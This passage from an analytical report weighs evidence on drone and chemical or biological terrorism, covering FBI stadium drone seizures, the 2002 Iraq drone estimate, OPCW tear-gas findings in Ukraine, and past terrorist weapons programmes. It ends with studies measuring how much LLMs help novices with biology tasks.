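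Fox News' *FBI says it disrupted alleged plot targeting UFC 250 event in DC* quotes Raia as saying that he was "less concerned about a mass 9/11 style attack" than about a single attacker. His warning is much closer to Scharre's view that crude attacks are coming than to the film's thousands of drones. The article also mentions a court filing in which an FBI agent wrote that he believed some of the alleged conspirators' messages referred to a possible attack on a football World Cup match in Kansas City. No court has ruled on that interpretation.

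ABC News' *At World Cup stadiums, there will be zero tolerance for drones* (2026) reported that law enforcement had long viewed drones over stadiums as a potential weapon of mass destruction. The term is broader than it sounds, since American criminal law applies it even to a single grenade.

During the World Cup, the FBI detected more than 1,600 drones trying to enter the no-drone zones around the venues and seized more than 700, according to Putman (2026), in *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup*. These figures count illegal flights, whatever the pilots intended. A fan who films the stadium with a drone breaks the same rule as an attacker, and Torphy and Hardee distinguish terrorists and criminals from irresponsible operators who ignore the rules.

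Earlier figures from American football have the same problem. A witness at a congressional hearing, quoted by Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage, reported 2,845 drone flights into restricted airspace over stadiums during National Football League games in 2023, up from about a dozen in the 2017 season. Part of that increase came from better tracking. Thousands of illegal flights a year show that drones are common and that many owners disregard the law. They would indicate a growing terrorist threat only if a meaningful share of the pilots meant harm. The FBI saw what it called a "concerning increase" in 2024 in drone crimes intended to injure people. That is more relevant to the threat than the number of flights, though it covers ordinary crime as well as terrorism.

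### Which autonomous weapons are likely to spread

The cases above from Africa and the United States involve drones flown by people, or alleged plans with no mention of autonomy. In *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk*, a study from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence research institute in London, O'Neill, Cranny-Evans and Ashbridge (2024) examine whether groups will go on to autonomous weapons. They call the spread of these weapons inevitable, but argue that the weapons are too varied for a single estimate of the risk, and divide them into three classes by sophistication.

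| Class | What it covers | Likelihood of spread | Effect if it spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum viable product | Home-made weapons that use commercial technology | Highest, especially among non-state groups | Low for each weapon, greater in large numbers |
| Military off the shelf | Finished weapons on sale to anyone with enough money | High, but slightly lower | Higher, especially in large numbers |
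| Boutique | Very expensive systems for specific military purposes | Low beyond the wealthiest states | Highest, because they could upset the balance between major powers |

The class of weapon that terrorists can most easily obtain therefore does the least damage per weapon. O'Neill and colleagues believe that non-state groups can already get the software, hardware and expertise for a minimally working autonomous weapon. But they say such weapons are often fragile and would change little for a modern army unless used in large numbers. A terrorist group that wanted to use them that way would face the same problem of organisation and supply as the Islamic State.

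Their ratings mostly concern the effect on armed forces, so the low rating for home-made weapons is less comforting for civilians than for soldiers.

Money is the main barrier to acquiring the finished military weapons in the middle class. According to the study, these weapons are already spreading rapidly to buyers who can afford them, including non-state groups. A group might avoid the difficult work of building its own by buying from a willing seller or getting them from a friendly government. The Houthis and some Libyan militias have obtained other drones from friendly governments.

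The study also explains why a group might not adopt a weapon it could get. A new weapon spreads only if it gives its users an advantage over what they already have, and in 2024 O'Neill and colleagues judged that advanced conventional weapons were still better than the two simpler classes in many areas. They expected this to change as the technology matured. In practice, a group like JNIM would compare a new weapon with a piloted quadcopter, which is cheap and seems to work well enough.

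### Whether any group has used one

Landmines aside, there is no well-documented public case of a non-state group using an autonomous weapon.

The closest known case of a non-state group using an autonomous armed drone is the Kargu-2 in Libya, where militias fought on the side that reportedly used it. But the UN panel's evidence that the drone acted autonomously has gaps, and the panel did not show that a militia operated one without Turkish help.

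The website Diálogo Américas republished Solano's article in October 2026 and added a list of key points that it labelled as AI-generated. According to one of these points, terrorist groups increasingly use autonomous drones that operate without human operators. No group or incident is named, so the claim is not evidence that this has happened.

Reports and photographs posted online in January 2025 suggested that the Islamic State's branch in Somalia had acquired a significant number of commercial drones with some autonomous features. Even if the reports are true, they do not show that the group had autonomous weapons, since many civilian drones can avoid obstacles or fly home by themselves.

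A group could have used an autonomous drone without outsiders noticing. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators had several wrecks to examine and a government eager to publicise what they found. Few attacks in rural Mali or Burkina Faso get that attention, and an army that has lost a base to JNIM may not be able to recover the wreckage. A jihadist group might announce such a weapon itself, as the Islamic State advertised its drones in 2017, but the Islamic State exaggerated, so a propaganda video would not be enough to prove that a group had used one.

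## Two state cases: Iraq's alleged biological drones and chemical irritants in Ukraine

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was developing a drone probably meant to deliver biological weapons. Investigators who searched the country after the invasion found no evidence of this. Ukraine has accused Russian forces of dropping tear gas on its soldiers from drones, and laboratories have confirmed that the gas was present. Both accusations concern states, so neither directly shows what a terrorist group could do. But they are the best public test of the premise that a drone that can carry a camera can also carry a harmful payload.

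### The October 2002 estimate on Iraq

The claim about Iraq came from a National Intelligence Estimate, which gives the joint judgement of the US intelligence agencies. The agencies finished it shortly before Congress voted on using force against Iraq. One week before the vote, the CIA released an unclassified version that differed strikingly from the original, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004), a Washington research institute.

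The agencies had some reason to suspect a link between Iraq's drones and biological weapons. Iraq had made biological weapons before the 1991 Gulf War and had hidden the programme from UN inspectors for years. It was also clearly working on new drones.

According to the *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), Iraq's drones could threaten neighbouring countries and US forces in the Persian Gulf. They could also threaten the United States if someone first brought them near or into the country. The agencies also reported that an Iraqi purchasing network had tried to buy commercial route-planning software with a map database that could help in choosing American targets.

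The software was the only item in that passage that pointed towards an attack on the United States, and it was weak evidence. Commercial software often includes maps that the buyer never asked for, and route planning is as useful for photography as for an attack. A map of America is still hard to explain if Iraq only wanted to watch its neighbours. Even on the worst reading, though, the purchase would have been some evidence of where Iraq wanted to fly the drone, but not of what it would carry.

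### The Air Force's dissent

One agency disagreed in writing. The US Air Force's director for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance did not accept that Iraq was developing drones mainly to deliver chemical or biological agents. He argued that the new drone's small size strongly suggested reconnaissance, "although CBW delivery is an inherent capability". (CBW stands for chemical and biological warfare.)

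The majority thought the drone could carry an agent, and the Air Force conceded this, since almost any aircraft can carry something. They disagreed about what Iraq wanted the drone for, which no measurement of the aircraft could settle. Mic's *The CIA Just Released the Documents That George W. Bush Used* quotes a longer passage from the declassified estimate, in which the Air Force wrote that delivery "probably is not the impetus" for Iraq's recent drone programmes.

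The public version left out the dissent. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reports that a later Senate inquiry singled out this omission because readers could not know that the agency primarily responsible for technical analysis of drones had disagreed. In a televised speech in October 2002, President George W. Bush cited the danger of Iraqi drones. The Australian Parliament's *A Comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* compares that month's public version with a fuller release that contains the dissent, published in July 2003, four months after the invasion began.

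The Air Force's expertise in aircraft does not fully explain why it was right, since that expertise did not necessarily extend to the Iraqi government's intentions. The other agencies may have given more weight to Iraq's past deceptions. But they needed some evidence linking the drone to a biological weapon, and they had only Iraq's suspicious history and an aircraft that might have been able to carry one.

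### Powell's speech

On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had declared that its drones had a short range, but that American intelligence had detected one flying 500 kilometres on autopilot in a test (Powell, 2003, *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council*). He said Iraq could use small drones to deliver biological agents to its neighbours or, if someone transported the drones, to other countries, including the United States.

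The test flight impressed even sceptics. A Carnegie Endowment analysis of the speech called the drones the only new weapons capability that Powell had clearly demonstrated. It described them as "a real and current threat" and a clear violation of the 150-kilometre limit that the UN had set for Iraq's missiles.

The test showed how far the drone could fly, and perhaps that Iraq had been dishonest about its range. It did not show that Iraq had a biological agent to put on the drone, or had ever tried to combine the two. The flight and the warning about biological agents came close together in the speech, so the solid evidence for the flight made the warning sound better supported than it was. The word "could" was accurate throughout, but an audience deciding about a war was likely to hear it as "intends to".

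The autopilot only kept the aircraft on its route, and nobody in 2003 suggested that Iraq had an autonomous weapon.

### What the investigators concluded

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a large American-led team of weapons specialists, searched for the programmes that the estimate had described. It found no stockpiles of biological agents, no mobile factories for making them, and no evidence that Iraq had designed its small drones to deliver such agents. In *Iraq*, a comparison of the pre-war estimates with the group's findings for the US Congress, Feickert (2004) described the result mildly, saying that some aspects of the missile and drone programmes differed from what the intelligence agencies had said.

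UN inspectors independently reached much the same view of the drones as the Air Force analysts and the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency, which had also said before the war that the drones were for reconnaissance. According to Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *United Nations*, the inspectors' 2004 report was the UN's most definitive account of the programme in the five years since it had set up the inspection agency.

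In April 2004, however, Charles Duelfer, who led the CIA's weapons search in Iraq, told Congress that his group had found advances in Iraq's drones that Iraq had not reported to the UN. The people who suspected concealment were right that Iraq was hiding something but wrong about what it was. A government under sanctions had several reasons to hide a drone that flew farther than allowed, and a biological payload was only one of them.

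The American claim could be true only if Iraq had a drone with enough range, an agent to put on it and a way to make the two work together, and had decided to combine them. There was good evidence that Iraq had the drone. The case for the other three conditions rested largely on the assumption that a government with Iraq's record would have taken every step it could.

In its fact sheet, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation infers danger from capability in much the same way. The Center may still be right about the danger. Investigators found no such weapon in Iraq, but that doesn't prove that one is impossible or show how well it would have worked. The case is evidence of how people reason from drones to payloads, and it suggests that such a claim needs separate support for each step.

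Intelligence agencies have good reason to warn before they are sure of intent, because waiting for proof may delay the warning too long. But they can report a capability without inferring a plan, as the Air Force did in two sentences.

### The accusations against Russia

In Ukraine the payload at issue is an irritant, mostly CS, a common form of tear gas. Police in many countries use it lawfully against crowds, but the Chemical Weapons Convention, to which both Russia and Ukraine belong, forbids using riot control agents as a method of warfare.

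Some of the early evidence came from a Russian battalion commander, who claimed in May 2023 to have dropped chemical agents on Ukrainian soldiers, according to the University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents*. His claim is not proof, since soldiers exaggerate, but he had no obvious reason to invent a violation of a treaty that his own government had signed.

On 1 May 2024 the US State Department formally accused Russia of breaking the convention. South China Morning Post's *Ukraine war* reported that the department accused Russian forces of using riot control agents as a method of warfare and of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. The department said that the use of these chemicals was not an isolated incident and that Russian forces probably wanted to drive Ukrainians out of fortified positions.

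The second charge is more serious, but there is much less public evidence for it. The later laboratory findings were about CS. Headlines about "chemical weapons in Ukraine" often merge the two charges.

A week after the American statement, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, considered the accusations from both Russia and Ukraine "insufficiently substantiated", according to Kyiv Independent's *Watchdog*. By then there were hundreds of recorded allegations against Russia, most of them involving drones.

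Ukraine told the OPCW's Executive Council in March 2026 that Russian forces used drones to drop these agents and force soldiers out of their shelters (Ukraine, 2026). Ukraine now says it has documented more than 14,000 cases since 2022, counting every means of delivery, not only drones. Independent laboratories have examined samples from a very small share of these cases.

### What the OPCW found

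Between November 2024 and June 2025, the OPCW published three reports at Ukraine's request. Each came from a technical assistance visit, in which OPCW experts help a member state examine evidence.

| Date | Who reported | Finding | User named |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OPCW | Both sides' accusations insufficiently substantiated | None |
| November 2024 | OPCW | CS in samples from an incident in September 2024 | None |
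| February 2025 | OPCW | CS in samples from three incidents in October 2024 | None |
| June 2025 | OPCW | CS again, including on the remains of a drone | None |
| November 2026 | Ukraine, with the OPCW's technical help | A drone dropped CS on a Ukrainian position in September 2024 | Russian forces |

The first report concerned an incident on 20 September 2024 near Illinka, a village in the Dnipropetrovsk region. The OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories, working separately, both found CS in material Ukrainians had collected from a trench and in the soil beside it. This was the first time the OPCW had confirmed CS in samples from the war zone. According to Ukrainska Pravda (2024), the OPCW stressed that the report did not try to identify the source or origin of the chemical.

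In its second report, the OPCW again blamed neither side (The Moscow Times, 2025). Its director-general at the time, Fernando Arias, still expressed "grave concern" in a statement issued with the findings (OPCW, 2025). The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* reports that the organisation's staff said they did not assign blame because of the limits of their mandate.

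In a technical assistance visit, the OPCW answers the question a member state puts to it, and these visits were about what the samples contained. Its silence on who was responsible therefore does not imply doubt. The OPCW has a separate team that names the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria, and Ukraine pointedly welcomed that team's fifth report in March 2026. No equivalent team has named perpetrators of chemical attacks in Ukraine.

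The third report, the OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025), is the most relevant to drones. It records the irritant CS on the remains of a drone as well as in other samples. That fits the Ukrainian account of how the gas arrived, though a wreck can also pick up a chemical from the ground around it. The laboratory results alone establish that CS was present at these places, but not who put it there or whether a drone delivered it.

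### Ukraine's own investigation

On 17 November 2026 the OPCW circulated a 79-page Ukrainian investigation of the September 2024 incident to its 193 member states. The investigation concludes that a Russian drone dropped CS tear gas. According to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026), it is the first to link the use of CS to the Russian military. The investigators relied partly on a video of the attack from a pro-Russian Telegram channel.

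OPCW staff checked how the Ukrainians had collected samples, examined digital evidence and tracked who handled it. They found the procedures consistent with the organisation's own standards. *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) separates three points that other coverage tends to conflate: the laboratories identified the chemical, Ukraine attributed its use to Russia, and the OPCW itself has not said who used it.

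Two days later Ukrainian prosecutors announced that a Russian colonel was suspected of ordering at least seven such attacks on border guards in the same area between September 2024 and January 2025. A notice of suspicion is only an accusation, and he is unlikely to appear before a Ukrainian court soon.

The evidence from Illinka is better than what outsiders have on the Zaporizhzhia drone. In both cases the investigators belong to a country at war with the accused. But two independent laboratories tested the Illinka samples and an international body reviewed how Ukraine had handled them, while nobody outside Ukraine has confirmed what the code in the Molniya was for. The review covered only procedure, and sound procedure makes tampering less likely but can't prove which army flew the drone.

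### Russia's denials and counter-accusations

Russia denies using prohibited chemicals. The Kremlin called the 2024 American accusation baseless. After the third OPCW report, Russia's mission in The Hague told TASS, the state news agency, that the reports on Ukraine had no real basis and misled the world. It called the material "alleged trophies" that the Ukrainians had seized.

That phrase raises a serious concern, because the samples reached the laboratories through Ukraine, which wants the world to blame Russia, and the OPCW's experts were not in the trench on the day. Some delegations questioned the team's methods as early as November 2024. Arias replied that the experts were "totally independent" and had explained in each report how they gathered and analysed the facts (OPCW, 2024). His answer deals well with the experts' competence, but the later review of Ukraine's record-keeping is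 a better answer to whether a party to the war could have prepared the evidence before the experts saw it.

Russia's newest objection is narrower. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Vladimir Tarabrin, the Russian envoy to the OPCW, said the Ukrainian investigation rested on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. If he were right, the attribution would lose an important piece of evidence, but the laboratory findings would not change because they never depended on the video.

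Russia also accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals. Fenin (2026), in *Следствие везли*, an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, says it does so regularly, planned to submit material at the OPCW's November session and expects OPCW experts to visit in 2027. A visit would be welcome because Russia's claims deserve the same treatment as Ukraine's. The OPCW has so far published no laboratory results that support Russia's claims. In May 2024 it found neither side's case good enough, and since then its position has changed only on Ukraine's claims.

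### Sanctions and diplomatic pressure

The United States sanctioned Russian state bodies and companies in 2024. That October, the United Kingdom sanctioned Russia's Radiological, Chemical and Biological Defence Troops, their commander and two of their laboratories, as Chemistry World reported. Both governments acted before the OPCW had confirmed CS in any sample, so they must have relied on their own intelligence.

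After the first two reports, the European Union imposed sanctions on the same troops and two military research centres on 20 May 2025, according to European Pravda's *EU hits Russia with sanctions for chemical weapons violations in Ukraine* (2025). In its legal act, the Council of the EU cites the OPCW's findings as "pointing to a pattern" of using riot control agents as a method of warfare.

That wording is careful, but the accompanying statement goes further than the OPCW did. Ukrinform's *EU sanctions Russia over use of chemical weapons in war against Ukraine* quotes the Council as saying outright that Russian forces had used the agents and that Russia had given no credible explanation. In the same statement, the Council called on the OPCW to identify in good time who had used them. The EU therefore sanctioned Russia knowing that no international body had yet found it responsible.

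By July 2026 the EU's chemical weapons list had grown to 31 people and six entities, according to Politis' *EU Sanctions Six Russian Scientists Over Chemical Weapons Programme*. The EU did not list the six scientists added that month for anything done in Ukraine, so the longer list is not evidence of a growing response to the tear gas.

Diplomatic pressure increased again in November 2026, when the OPCW's members met in The Hague. Russia lost to Poland and Estonia in its fourth consecutive failed bid for a seat on the Executive Council (Ukrinform, *Росія вчетверте поспіль не пройшла до Виконавчої ради Організації із заборони хімзброї*, 2026). On 25 November, officials from 34 countries and the EU called for an immediate end to the use of toxic chemicals and riot control agents in Ukraine. Fenbert (2026), in *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons*, quotes their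 demand that the next steps include identifying the perpetrators "through the mechanisms of the OPCW".

None of this has visibly changed what happens at the front. Sanctions on a military unit do little if the unit keeps no money in Europe and buys nothing there openly. The 34 countries were still calling for an immediate stop two and a half years after the first American measures.

### What the irritants show about small changes

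If the Ukrainian account is right, the third premise of the augmentation argument also holds for tear gas. An army that already had drones for dropping explosives apparently came to use them routinely to drop tear gas, without needing new aircraft or AI.

Western intelligence agencies found that Russian forces used the gas to drive soldiers into the open and then fired on them, according to Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. The irritant made ordinary weapons more effective, but was nothing like a weapon of mass killing itself. It made the drone more useful to an army with guns trained on the trench, and would help a lone attacker without such guns much less.

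Using tear gas also did not require the steps that were missing in Iraq. Governments already make and store it for their police, so Russia did not have to develop an agent or work out how to use one. Biological weapons have no such ready-made supply, so how easily an army can drop an irritant is almost no guide to how easily anyone could use a pathogen.

The attacks also do not support the premise about autonomy. The accounts describe people flying drones, one at a time, to positions they already knew about, and nothing in the OPCW's findings or Ukraine's published allegations suggests that software chose the targets. Replacing those pilots with software might allow more such attacks, but the Chemical Weapons Convention would still forbid them.

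The case is more worrying as a test of enforcement. Ukraine had samples, a video, the help of an international organisation and the support of dozens of governments, and the attacker was an army whose positions everyone knew. Even so, it took more than two years for a public report to name the attacker in a single incident. Investigators would have less to start from if an unknown group used a drone in the same way and left no video.

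## Why terrorists have seldom succeeded with biological and chemical weapons

Unlike an army with a ready supply of tear gas, a terrorist group that wanted a deadlier payload for its drones would first have to obtain one. Three groups have made serious attempts: the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, al-Qaeda and the Islamic State. They had money, committed leaders and members with scientific training, yet none is known to have killed anyone with a biological weapon, and their chemical attacks killed far fewer people than their leaders wanted.

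### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum was an apocalyptic cult with tens of thousands of followers, who gave it hundreds of millions of dollars. It recruited talented young scientists, and in the 1990s it ran the most extensive non-state biological weapons programme yet uncovered, according to Bleek's *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*.

That programme failed. The cult had more success with chemicals, and in March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) reproduces a toll of 13 deaths and 6,252 injuries. It also reproduces the main conclusions of a study by Richard Danzig, Marc Sageman and others, who had interviewed imprisoned members of the cult.

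Danzig and his colleagues traced many of Aum's difficulties to the way it was run. The leaders did most of the important work themselves, which kept it secret but shut out members with useful skills. The strict hierarchy let the cult start and fund a programme quickly, but it also gave power to people who were badly placed to judge the work. The researchers expected other terrorist groups to have similar problems.

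The police pursued Aum remarkably slowly, partly because no Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas. Even so, occasional police action, or just the expectation of it, badly disrupted the weapons programmes. This is encouraging for countries with more active police forces.

The study found that Aum persisted despite accidents and repeated failures, and that significant failures came before or alongside its successes. The researchers therefore thought that a group's failures might be "less a source of comfort than a warning". This caution is fair, though persistence led to success only in the chemical programme. They concluded that terrorists who want to kill many people will probably find chemical weapons easier to obtain than biological ones. The most alarming arguments about drones depend on terrorists obtaining biological weapons.

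### Al-Qaeda

Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's founder, called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty. *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2025) describes how the group set up laboratories in Afghanistan before 2001, trained members in chemical and biological warfare and recruited qualified scientists. Its biological project had not produced a usable weapon when the American-led invasion ended it.

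Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who led the CIA's task force on the subject, called the programme methodical, professional and "highly compartmentalized", meaning that each person knew only a small part of the work. This protects secrecy but, as Aum found, it also keeps useful knowledge from the people who need it.

Later plots linked to al-Qaeda in Europe and the United States mostly ended in arrests, but its branch in Iraq carried out attacks with crude chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007. Charles Faddis, who headed the CIA's operations against the bombers, said that people died in the explosions but the chlorine killed nobody.

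### The Islamic State

The Islamic State grew out of that Iraqi branch and had much greater resources. UNITAD, the UN team that investigated Islamic State crimes in Iraq, called the group's chemical weapons programme the most sophisticated by any non-state group so far, according to UN News' *UN investigative team outlines findings around ISIL chemical weapons use*. The committee that made all the group's weapons had a budget of more than $1 million a month. Hundreds of people worked on the chemical programme, and the group advertised for scientists, some of whom came from Western countries.

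The programme also had good facilities. UNITAD's *ISIL (Da'esh) Chemical and Biological Weapons Program in Iraq* reports that the group seized the University of Mosul and used its laboratories. The group developed at least eight toxic substances and turned two of them into weapons.

The best documented attack was on Taza Khurmatu, a small Iraqi town, in March 2016. The group's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, ordered it "with the purpose of causing as many casualties as possible". Two children died and thousands of people sought medical treatment. A local judge said that survivors still suffered from chronic disease and psychological trauma, so the death toll greatly understates the harm. But the attack did not cause the mass killing that al-Baghdadi wanted.

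UN News reports at least 12 other chemical attacks in Iraq, with unconfirmed reports of 35 more. UNITAD's factsheet is more cautious, stating that the group "may have" carried out the 12. UNITAD also thinks the authorities may have stopped four attempts in Baghdad in the summer of 2016. In Syria, international inspectors concluded that the group had used mustard gas while trying to capture the town of Marea in 2015, according to the United Nations' *Syria’s Full Cooperation Essential to Closing Chemical Weapons File*. The group considered developing anthrax, but UNITAD found no evidence that it used a biological agent in any attack.

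The Islamic State probably got further than al-Qaeda because it could work more openly, advertising for staff and running laboratories in a city it governed. But a group that governs a city is also easy to find, and a military coalition took the territory back. Groups that work in secret to avoid such attacks find it harder to develop these weapons.

The group was arming drones in the same years, so it is the best test of whether terrorists with both technologies would combine them. In their published findings, the UN investigators describe chemical weapons in rockets, mortars and improvised bombs. They do not mention drones, so the findings don't show whether the group considered combining the two and decided against it.

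No public case involves a non-state group, a biological weapon and an autonomous drone together. Nor is there a well-documented attack in which a non-state group used a piloted drone to carry a biological weapon. The best-known allegation of biological drones was made against a state, Iraq, and was unfounded.

### Bergen's change of mind about the threat

In September 2026 the journalist Peter Bergen, a vice president of the research organisation New America, argued that American officials had exaggerated this threat after the 11 September 2001 attacks, but that AI and synthetic biology might now make it real. Synthetic biology is the design and construction of genetic material, including whole viruses.

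The earlier fear was understandable. Weeks after the attacks, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, killing five people. Dick Cheney, the vice president, began travelling with a biohazard suit. The letters seemed to show that foreign terrorists had biological weapons, but the FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US government biological weapons researcher, had acted alone. By then the United States had invaded Iraq, partly because officials feared that Saddam Hussein would give such weapons to al-Qaeda. Bergen points out that the war instead helped create the group that attacked Iraqis with chlorine.

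He also compares Ivins with Omar Mateen, who shot and killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016. Mateen had no training from a terrorist group, yet he killed about ten times as many people as Ivins, one of the country's leading specialists in biological weapons. Terrorists who want to kill civilians usually have easier ways to do it.

Bergen gives several reasons why the future may be different. Terrorists are often well educated. In a study of 79 men behind five major jihadist attacks, he and a colleague found that more than half had attended university and engineering was the most popular subject. In August 2026 scientists at Stanford University announced that an AI program had designed 16 new viruses, none of them pathogens. A study published that July, based on interviews with 27 former Boko Haram members, found that the Nigerian group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives.

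These facts are less worrying when considered separately. Engineers are not necessarily trained in microbiology, and Aum failed even with scientists. The Stanford team had expertise and a proper laboratory, and Bergen himself writes that making new viruses is still highly complex. The Boko Haram interviews are better evidence because they concern real terrorists. They show that a group will use AI for weapons it already understands, but Bergen acknowledges that none of this work involved weapons of mass destruction.

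Bergen finds the present warnings more believable than those of 2002 because they come from leaders of the AI industry rather than politicians. These executives know their products better than anyone outside their companies, but they know less about terrorist groups. Calling a product dangerously powerful can also advertise it. But a company that warns of mass killing invites regulation, so dismissing the warnings as marketing would be too cynical. Tests of the models are a better guide than the executives' motives.

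### Harmouch's case that al-Qaeda's interest persists

Sara Harmouch, who runs a national security consultancy, is more worried about one group, al-Qaeda. She argues that it wants weapons of mass destruction as much as it ever did, and that they are now easier to pursue because the group has new safe havens, American intelligence agencies can see less of what it does, and the technology is cheaper and more widely available.

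Harmouch's evidence of intent is a series of publications by senior al-Qaeda figures since 2022. In one from July 2023, the group's de facto leader, Saif al-Adel, argued that only possessing such weapons would deter its enemies. He also stressed how much terror they cause, and a group that values fear has reason to exaggerate its interest and progress. Another senior figure claimed that al-Qaeda had made "significant strides" in nuclear research. Harmouch thinks this claim has some basis because several of the group's old specialists are free, but that does not show they are working on weapons.

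She has better support for her claims about safe havens and intelligence. The UN reported in 2024 that al-Qaeda had up to eight new training camps in Afghanistan, and its affiliates control large areas of the Sahel. A small laboratory would also be harder to find now. Avril Haines, then the US director of national intelligence, said in 2023 that her agencies could collect less information in Afghanistan than when American troops were there.

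American intelligence agencies have not mentioned al-Qaeda's interest in these weapons in their annual threat assessment since 2012. Harmouch takes this as a sign of neglect. It could also mean that analysts examined the threat and judged it small, and outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right.

The weakest part of her argument is her explanation of why al-Qaeda has never succeeded in attacking the United States with such a weapon. She credits the relentless work of the United States and its allies, and rules out a lack of ambition "or even technical capability". Yet she later compares the group's unfinished biological project in Afghanistan with Aum's failure, which she attributes to gaps in capability. Both explanations are probably partly true, since police pressure also disrupted Aum. But if a lack of skill was also a serious obstacle, weaker surveillance would remove only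 one barrier.

Harmouch acknowledges that direct evidence of active work on these weapons is limited and that nobody knows how far al-Qaeda is using the new technologies. She lists commercial drones among the developments that concern her, but she describes no attack in which a group used one to carry a chemical or biological weapon.

*Implications of the Pandemic for Terrorist Interest in Biological Weapons*, published in May 2022 by RAND, an American policy institute, reached a calmer conclusion about whether the COVID-19 pandemic would tempt terrorists. The paper judged it unlikely, though not impossible, that al-Qaeda or the Islamic State would pursue biological weapons, because the work is difficult and easier alternatives exist. It predates the statements that Harmouch cites, so it does not answer her evidence, but al-Qaeda still has those easier alternatives.

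Biological weapons also suit few political aims. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* points out that an attacker cannot control when or where a contagious disease spreads, and so may harm the people he claims to fight for. This should discourage a group that wants to govern territory or win supporters. It is less likely to discourage an apocalyptic cult, which is one reason Aum remains a worrying example despite its failures.

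### Skill and organisation as the lasting obstacle

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, disputes the idea that technology is about to put biological weapons within terrorists' reach. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she notes that people have predicted this with each new advance in biology since the 1980s. She argues that the predictions keep failing because they treat access to information and equipment as the main obstacle.

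She argues that the real obstacle is tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully put into words. For example, someone can read a good cookbook and still cook badly. Individuals can pass on some of this knowledge only by working side by side with others for a long time, while the rest is held by a team as a whole and is lost if the team breaks up.

Her main example is from the Soviet Union, which had one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. When it moved production of a weapon from the institute that had designed it to another facility, the new staff had detailed written instructions but still needed five years, and in-person help from the original scientists, to produce it. If trained staff with government support struggled this much, a small group working from documents should find it much harder.

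Organisation matters as well because turning an agent into a weapon takes several stages that need different skills, and somebody has to coordinate them. In the article *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) found that these problems also affected smaller programmes, including Aum's, and that secrecy made them worse by restricting the spread of knowledge. A terrorist group in a country with a functioning police force has to work in secret.

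On this view, AI mostly supplies more information, which was never scarce. A chatbot can write instructions, but a beginner can't tell whether they contain a serious mistake, and even correct instructions don't provide practical skill. She accepts that AI may help experts solve problems, which is a significant concession because Ivins was an expert.

The argument is also limited because much of her evidence comes from governments that wanted weapons on a military scale, and a group planning a smaller attack might need less. Nor can we tell from past cases how the next technology will change the work. In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book on the subject, the political scientist Lynn Eden praised the book but asked whether its claims would still hold once gene editing had become much easier. The same question now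 applies to AI, and researchers have begun to test it directly.

### What tests of AI models have found

Most recent concern is about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. According to METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The score showed that the model had expert knowledge, but not that a beginner could use that knowledge.

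Two studies published in February 2026 tested this. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology tasks they could do on a computer. Those with access to LLMs did better than those with only the internet, and even better than experts. The researchers concluded that LLMs had substantially lowered the barrier to expert-level biological knowledge.

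The other study took place in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading LLMs of the time. The participants worked on laboratory tasks without human guidance in 39 sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

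Only four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them. Those with LLMs tended to get further through the individual steps. Pooling all the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that LLMs made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from slightly less likely to about 2.6 times as likely. Participants who used LLMs came to think less of them, while those without LLMs increasingly believed they would have helped.

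The two studies give Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument a good deal of support. LLMs gave novices knowledge, but this did little to help them finish practical work. The trial tested only part of what a weapons programme would need, and participants did not have to obtain materials in secret or hide from the police.

The trial is best read as a measurement of the barrier in mid-2025, not a lasting guarantee. So few people succeeded that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Its participants were mostly undergraduates, so it provides little evidence of what LLMs could do for a trained biologist with bad intentions. The models are also more than a year old, and AI companies have released much stronger ones since. The trial would need to be repeated with current models to find out whether the gap between knowledge and practical work has narrowed.

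### Warnings and safeguards from AI companies

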